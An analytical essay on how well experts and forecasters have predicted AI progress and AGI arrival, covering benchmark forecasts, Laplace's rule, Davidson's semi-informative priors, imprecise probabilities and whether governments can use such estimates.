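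These forecasts also suggest that the experts went wrong by expecting progress to continue at an older, slower pace. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, so the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implies one doubling every seven months. That is the pace METR originally estimated, but progress had sped up a year or more before the survey. At the more recent pace of one doubling about every four months, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast.

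*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, has been more accurate than most forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Revenue has grown faster than it described: the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But its most dramatic events depend on AI speeding up AI research during 2027, and we can't infer from two years of roughly correct trends whether that will happen. Even at a constant 80% of the scenario's pace, events it placed 30 months away would take more than 37 months to arrive.

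Todd wrote in October about forecasts for the end of December, and that timing favours his conclusion. A forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a score passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. The same is true of AGI dates. A forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem can be proved wrong by 2026, but a forecast of 2028 can't be shown to be too early before then.

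Forecasts for 2025 avoid this problem, because the year is complete, and they look better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts for two other tests were too low:

- **Cybench (hacking tasks):** forecast 62%, result 82%
- **OSWorld (simple computer tasks):** forecast 60%, result 72.6%

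Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but at that point it had recorded the result as 66.3%.

Forecasters' success on FrontierMath depended on a recent surprise. The best score had been 2% until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, the best score had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 made before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher numbers, which they could do without any theory because they knew o3's score.

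An older tournament shows the same bias over a longer period. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI most, and that scores beat expectations on benchmarks including MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY.

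### Predictions that were too early

Company leaders have instead tended to predict advances too early, though Todd thinks only by a little. He suggests that if they promised something within six months, expecting it in 6 to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives them lower marks. This website grades prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five of its 11. One had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and three others:

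- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't give a general success rate. The Ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while the same prediction may fit Todd's rule.

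Applying that rule would not have corrected the forecasts about radiologists, whom hospitals still employ ten years after Hinton spoke, or the early forecasts about driverless cars. In 2016, Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers in 2021, and the president of Lyft, a ride-hailing company, expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Neither happened. In both fields, software did well on tests long before it could take over the work. A radiologist also advises other doctors and deals with unusual cases, and a car has to cope with whatever happens on the road.

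The forecasters who were surprised by AI's test scores did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that there have been none. This is modest evidence of skill, since a national economy usually looks much the same after 18 months.

### What forecasters expect now

In spring 2026, before most of this year's results in mathematics, the expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. The panel's main definition compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the same report describes a higher standard of skill, AI that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

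The panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8. The experts' average had risen only slightly since the previous summer, from 7.86 to 8.06.

Another of their forecasts will be easier to check than the AGI date. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The superforecasters say 2028 and the public says 2037. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. That would take 10 months at the recent pace and 17 months at the older one, so on either trend it would happen in 2027. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts to be right, and we should know fairly soon whether it has.

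Critics have shown that such surveys can easily mislead. In 2025, the institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked its experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance that the experts gave to that scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the expected share of the panel choosing a scenario is different from the chance that the scenario happens. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could answer 23%, and so could one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second expert thinks that the panel might agree on rapid progress.

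The Forecasting Research Institute has since corrected its wording, as a commenter notes under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. The institute's AGI question avoids the problem by asking directly for the probability that most of the panel will agree.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the survey report, not speaking for the institute, replied that the wording "best matching" covered such cases, but seeing that scenario labelled "slow" may well have changed respondents' idea of normal progress.

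Individual forecasters disagree more than the panel's medians suggest. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree most about whether AI will soon improve itself so fast, on a fixed supply of chips, that it surpasses every human expert. Erdil puts the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10–20%, because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

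Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still much earlier than the timeline he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed on the same podcast in 2025, in a segment Patel titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge, and a calculation with Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose someone trusts the two equally, and takes Kokotajlo's probability of the feedback loop as 50% and Erdil's as 20%. If the loop doesn't happen, that person's trust in Erdil should rise from 50% to only 62%. If it does happen, their trust in Kokotajlo should rise to 71%. Even a forecaster who gave the right odds could be wrong about the outcome. Many forecasts would be needed to tell which of the two is more accurate, and the first arrival of AGI is a single event.

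Others revised their views in the same month, after METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had sped up. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these revisions and notes that there are many sceptics. Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training language models from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that AI's weakness at learning limits its usefulness at work.

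### What a shared error shows

When most forecasters miss in the same direction, they may be poorly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated, as groups often are, if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts, which generally matched how often the events occurred. But the researchers also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A good overall record can hide opposite errors that cancel out, for example if forecasters underestimate progress in AI and overestimate it in climate technology.

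The recent misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent misses would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. Suppose forecasters reasonably gave the faster pace a 30% chance of lasting. Then 30% of the time, nearly all their median forecasts for mathematics, coding and time horizons would be too low together, even though no one had made a mistake.

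Bad luck becomes a less likely explanation when forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Three independent surprises with a 30% chance each would all happen less than 3% of the time, and AI has beaten expectations in the 2022 tournament, the researchers' surveys and the panel's forecasts. Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that progress surprises her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now, so well-judged forecasts would move later about as often as earlier. A few forecasts have moved later. The average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from 50 years away in 2020 to a median of 2033 in February 2026, but it moved two years later over the last 12 months of that period, as 80,000 Hours notes.

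Todd's account of his errors suggests that some came from missing theory and others from mistakes he could correct. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. A theory of how far reinforcement learning can improve a model might have settled the question. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. This was partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, but nobody had a theory for estimating the size of that gap.

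Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. Near the bottom of an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise as equal to one from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected this and put more weight on the faster trend. His revenue forecast may now turn out too high.

So forecasters can reduce the bias without a theory, at least for scores on existing tests. But moving every AI forecast earlier by the same rule would be a mistake, since it would have made the predictions about radiologists and driverless cars even worse. The panel's definition of AGI falls between these cases. It requires ability rather than adoption, but across whole occupations, including the parts that tests leave out.

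Even if 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, it is unclear how much earlier the forecast should be. The researchers overestimated the time AI would need to write simple Python code by a factor of 2.5 to 5, and the time it would need to solve a Millennium Prize problem by a factor of about 17. Dividing the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 by 2.5 to 5 gives AGI between 2031 and 2036, and dividing by 17 gives 2027. Both corrections come from questions on which AI had already beaten the forecast, because the questions on which it will fall behind are still open.

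## If understanding is thin, how uncertain should a forecast be?

Past errors suggest that AGI will come earlier than most experts expect, but not how much earlier. *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* recommends trusting experts less, because they can't explain why their own systems work. It gives the example of overfitting. Older machine learning theory predicted that a model with too many parameters would memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones, but deep networks have enormous numbers of parameters and often do well on new examples.

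This is a fair reason to give an expert's date less weight, but it leaves open what we should believe instead. Most of the replies in the essay's comments discuss that question.

### The replies to the essay

One commenter agreed that experts know less than they seem to, but added that this "cuts both ways". If nobody understands deep learning, nobody can know that it lacks something AGI needs. This is a good reply to the essay's author, who wrote in the discussion that general intelligence requires something qualitatively different from GPT-3. Knowing that would require some of the theory described as missing in the essay. The reply is much weaker against a sceptic who claims only not to know.

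Another commenter asked why a wait of at least 50 years should be the default that other views have to overcome. The answer depends on the length of the period. Ambitious technologies rarely arrive in any particular year, so a low probability for next year needs little defence. But small yearly chances add up, and a constant 1% a year comes to about 40% over 50 years. To keep the total below 10%, the yearly chance has to stay at about 0.2% or less, and someone that confident needs an argument beyond the lack of a theory. A commenter offered to join the author in arguing against anyone who gave AGI more than a 90% chance within 50 years, but asked how anyone could justify less than 10%.

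A third reply concerns symbolic AI, the older approach in which people wrote a program's rules by hand. If a lack of theory makes experts less trustworthy, having a theory should make them more trustworthy. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that if one answer to a question would lower your confidence, the other must raise it, because your present confidence is an average of what it would be after each answer. Experts on symbolic AI understood their programs much better than today's researchers understand neural networks, yet the commenter argued that it would have been a mistake 50 years ago to trust their dates for AGI.

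This is the weakest of the three replies. Those experts understood their programs but had no theory of how many rules common sense would require, and one bad record doesn't show that theory is useless to forecasters in general. But their record does expose a gap in the essay's comparison with physics. Astronomers have a theory of the thing they predict, whereas a complete theory of deep learning would explain how networks learn but might not explain what a network must learn to become an AGI.

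A commenter in the discussion also offered some evidence that requires no theory, listing what had improved since the 1950s even if the algorithms had not: cheap chips, fast connections between them, programming tools and the willingness to spend millions of dollars to run a learning algorithm. If somebody found the right algorithm, most of the other ingredients would be ready. The author agreed that this progress had happened but still had no idea how far away AGI was.

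### Does uncertainty mean that AGI is far off?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that not knowing how to build AGI is almost no evidence that it is far away, though people often treat it as a reason to expect a long wait. He gives two examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that such a reaction was impossible in uranium.

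Yudkowsky thinks a confident "50 years" usually reflects a feeling of not seeing how to do something, which researchers have until shortly before they succeed. That feeling is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of being near, and experts would feel baffled 90% of the time when it is near and 95% of the time when it is far off. By Bayes' rule, learning that experts are baffled lowers the 20% to only 19%.

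Yudkowsky also doubted that the experts had reasoned their way to their dates. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers: a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should have had a long list of easier things to rule out for two years. The same test is useful for questioning people who are sure AGI is near. They should be able to say what AI will certainly be able to do in two years, and what they would conclude if it couldn't.

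Yudkowsky's historical cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because he chose them for their surprising endings. Many people who said "50 years" about some technology were right, or were too optimistic. To find out how much we can learn from a baffled expert, we would need a list of such statements compiled without knowing how they turned out. He accepts that AGI may be decades away, but he denies that anybody could know this without understanding which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find.

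Yudkowsky's title refers to his view that fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He supports this with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire, without sounding an alarm. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would make it as socially acceptable to act on the prospect of AGI, and that forecasters would remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until AGI was very near.

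Grace (2021) objects to both parts. She found many cases in which people ignored real fire alarms. She also argues that societies usually respond to danger without such an alarm, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She expects evidence about AGI to keep accumulating until AGI arrives.

Later events support Yudkowsky on one point and Grace on another. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here, others looked at the same test scores and disagreed, much as Yudkowsky expected. But forecasters have changed their estimates. The dates on Metaculus, for example, have moved decades earlier since 2020, which fits Grace's account better.

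The opposite mistake is to assume that ignorance justifies one particular number. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises people who conclude that everything will be fine because the future of AI is completely uncertain. It recommends a probability of 50% for a statement one knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". That works for a single meaningless statement but not for a series of dates, because someone who gave 50% to AGI by 2036 and 50% to AGI by 2076 would leave no chance of it arriving in between. Even a forecaster who wants to assume very little has to choose how to spread the probability over time.

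### Laplace's rule

One way to spread the probability comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only how many times it has risen before. We can apply his method to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. We assume that the chance of success, p, is unknown but the same every year, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

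After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). This is the same as if one had seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began, and then taken the share of successes. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 there had been 70 failures, and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. Each further failure lowers it slightly. The chance of failing in all of the next m years is

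71/72 × 72/73 × … × (70 + m)/(71 + m) = 71/(71 + m)

because all the other numbers cancel. The chance of AGI within m years is therefore

P = 1 − 71/(71 + m)

This rule gives a 12% chance of AGI within 10 years and a 41% chance within 50. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097. In 1976, the same rule would have put the 50% date only 21 years ahead, because fewer years had passed without AGI.

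A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a different case, rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. The die's odds are known, so failed rolls are no reason to change that estimate. Nobody knows the yearly odds of AGI, so under Laplace's rule each year without it is a small reason to expect a longer wait.

The rule assumes that AGI hasn't arrived. If it arrived with language models, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, the record contains a success and the calculation doesn't apply. A forecaster must therefore pick a definition of AGI before using even this simple method.

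The result also depends heavily on when the trials began:

| Start of the trials | Failures by 2026 | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, during the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 4% | 18% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% | 41% |
| 2000, when brain-like computing power became affordable, by one estimate | 26 | 27% | 65% |

These start dates come from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. A start date excludes years, such as 1850, when the failure to build AGI is weak evidence about the chances today. A forecaster who believes that serious attempts became possible only with enough computing power will choose a late date and get a much higher probability.

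### Semi-informative priors

Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for AGI because in 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Those chances are unreasonably high for such an ambitious project. The figures also depend on the length of a trial. Counting in months gives 99% for the first ten years, and counting in two-year periods gives 83%.

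The second problem has almost disappeared. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 12% to 13% chance of AGI in the next ten years, whether one counts in months, years or pairs of years. The first problem remains, because a rule that starts out far too optimistic is still somewhat too optimistic after 70 failures.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. If that chance is 1/N and the other assumptions stay the same, the chance of AGI within m years, after n years without it, becomes

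P = 1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N = 2. With 70 failures since 1956, other values give much lower results:

| Chance in the first year | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 4% |

Davidson favours values from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as a central estimate. He got these by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. For example, he listed 11 technologies and discoveries that serious scientific fields had set out to achieve, and found that the median took 75 years. He calls all these comparisons fairly weak, and thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

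Under this formula, the long wait for AGI also changes the estimate little. If the chance in the first year was 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/370. Anyone who now gives AGI a very low probability on this basis must have thought it extremely hard before research began, because the failures since then can't account for much of it.

A trial doesn't have to be a year. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold in a year. That year then contains about 139 trials, so there are many more chances of success than in a year when computing power stands still. Writing in 2021, Davidson got these central estimates for AGI by 2036:

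- 4% when counting calendar years
- 8% when counting researchers' work
- 15% when counting compute

He gave each method a weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted these weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

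A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's work, called the method useless, arguing that there was never a clear first trial whose odds anyone could estimate. Davidson answers that people can use the method without believing in literal trials. It produces a range of possible waiting times, and they can judge whether that range is reasonable without asking how AI research really works. This is a good defence of the formula, but the forecast then depends entirely on the inputs, which are guesses.

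The method's main weakness is that it ignores what AI can do. Davidson compares its user to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much work AI researchers had done, how much compute they had used and that AGI still didn't exist. In 2021, he thought this made the forecasts for the next few years too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, AI had solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the same omission probably makes the forecasts too low. Such a prior is best used as a starting point, or as a fallback when a more detailed model might be wrong.

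### Combining a trend with a prior

Suppose a forecaster has extended a trend and found a 70% chance of AGI by some date. She thinks there is a 40% chance that her model is sound. If it isn't, she would fall back on a broad prior that gives 10% by the same date. Her overall probability is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

She can reach 34% without a theory of intelligence or of deep learning. She does have to judge how far to trust the trend, and a different judgement gives a different answer:

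| Trust in the trend model | With a prior of 10% | With a prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 38% |
| 40% | 34% | 46% |
| 80% | 58% | 62% |

A forecast made with little trust in the model depends mostly on the prior. At 20% trust, raising the prior from 10% to 30% raises the forecast by 16 points, from 22% to 38%, while at 80% trust it adds only 4 points. People who stress how little we understand therefore rely on their priors more than anyone else. They have the most reason to explain where those priors come from, since a lack of understanding supports 22% and 38% equally well.

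The same calculation applies to a sceptic's model. The sceptical November 2025 essay on scaling put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. If its author had been 90% sure of the essay's reasoning and had used Laplace's rule in case it was wrong, which gave about 9% for those seven years, the overall probability would have been about 1%, at least ten times the essay's figure. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the 10% chance that the reasoning was wrong. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000 with the same prior, the author would have needed to be about 99% sure of the reasoning, even though nobody fully understands the technology.

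A forecaster's trust in a model can also change with experience. Suppose the trend model gave a 60% chance to an advance that has since happened, while the broad prior gave it 10%. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the trend model should rise from 40% to 80%, which raises her probability of AGI from 34% to 58%.

A correct prediction about next year's scores is evidence that the trend will continue, but not that its target amounts to AGI. A forecaster who is 80% sure that the trend will continue, but only 50% sure that reaching the target would mean AGI, should be 40% confident in the whole model. More data of the same kind can only make her surer of the trend, so it can never raise her confidence in the whole model above 50%.

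### Is one probability too precise?

Some philosophers would object to a figure as precise as 34%. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 34% might have no reason to prefer that figure to 30% or 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes representing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion.

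The best-known argument for this uses an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is one in three. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chance of winning that bet is two in three. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. If beliefs can be imprecise, the chance of blue is anything from zero to two thirds, and both choices reflect a reasonable dislike of unknown odds.

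AGI looks more like the blue marbles than the red ones. On a committee estimating the chance of AGI within ten years, one member might use Davidson's central estimate and give 3%, another might use Laplace's rule and give 12%, and a third might trust a trend and give 70%. A reader would learn much more about the state of the evidence from that range than from an average.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies that a probability isn't meant to show how much someone knows. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that one suspects is biased toward an unknown side. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask. The blog adds that vague words are worse, since "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and people might act very differently on those two numbers.

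A more practical reply is that people have to act, and their actions imply probabilities. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to avoid $20 billion in losses if AGI arrives within ten years. Spending the money pays off, on average, if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5%. A government that refuses to give a probability must still decide whether to spend the money, and either way it acts as if the chance is above or below 5%.

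This is right, but it proves less than defenders of single numbers need. The decision shows whether the government is acting on a probability above or below 5%, but not whether it believes 6% or 60%. Many decisions don't require anything more exact. The whole committee would vote to prepare if preparing cost $200 million, which would put the threshold at 1%, and would vote against it at $16 billion, which would put the threshold at 80%. The members disagree only when the threshold is between 3% and 70%, and in that range a forecaster who wants to be useful has to side with some members against others.

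A wide range doesn't remove the need to defend a prior either, because choosing who sits on the committee is the same problem as choosing a prior. If one member gives AGI a probability of exactly zero, no evidence short of its arrival can change that member's mind, so the bottom of the range will stay at zero.

### Can governments use such estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a political objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the people its policies will burden, and that trust in a forecaster isn't such a reason. The estimates they discuss also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, after participants had spent months trying to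 persuade each other.

They also show why a good track record can't settle who is right about very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better.

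Only part of this applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Most forecasts give AGI by 2040 a probability far from 0 or 1, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast AI milestones if the milestones are clearly defined. Their point about rare events applies to a sceptic who puts the chance of AGI within a few years at one in a million. No record of good forecasts on ordinary questions could show that the sceptic is right and someone who says 1% is wrong.

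Their recommendation goes beyond their argument. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, but they also reject restrictions on AI development and say that these would probably increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable, and whether good policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Both questions are fair, and the second matters because a government that considers only the low end of a range is in effect relying on a single estimate.

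Some planners already work with the whole range. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that many timelines are plausible, including very capable AGI before 2030. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place at short notice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares AGI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on their probability. It recommends plans that can adapt to events and withstand shocks.

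Such plans reduce the need for an exact date, but they require money and attention, and a government can't prepare equally for everything that might happen. A safety method that takes 15 years to develop is worth starting now if AGI is likely to come in 2050, but it would be ready too late if AGI arrives in 2030. Someone dividing a fixed budget between that method and a cruder one that would be ready in two years must decide how much weight to give each date.
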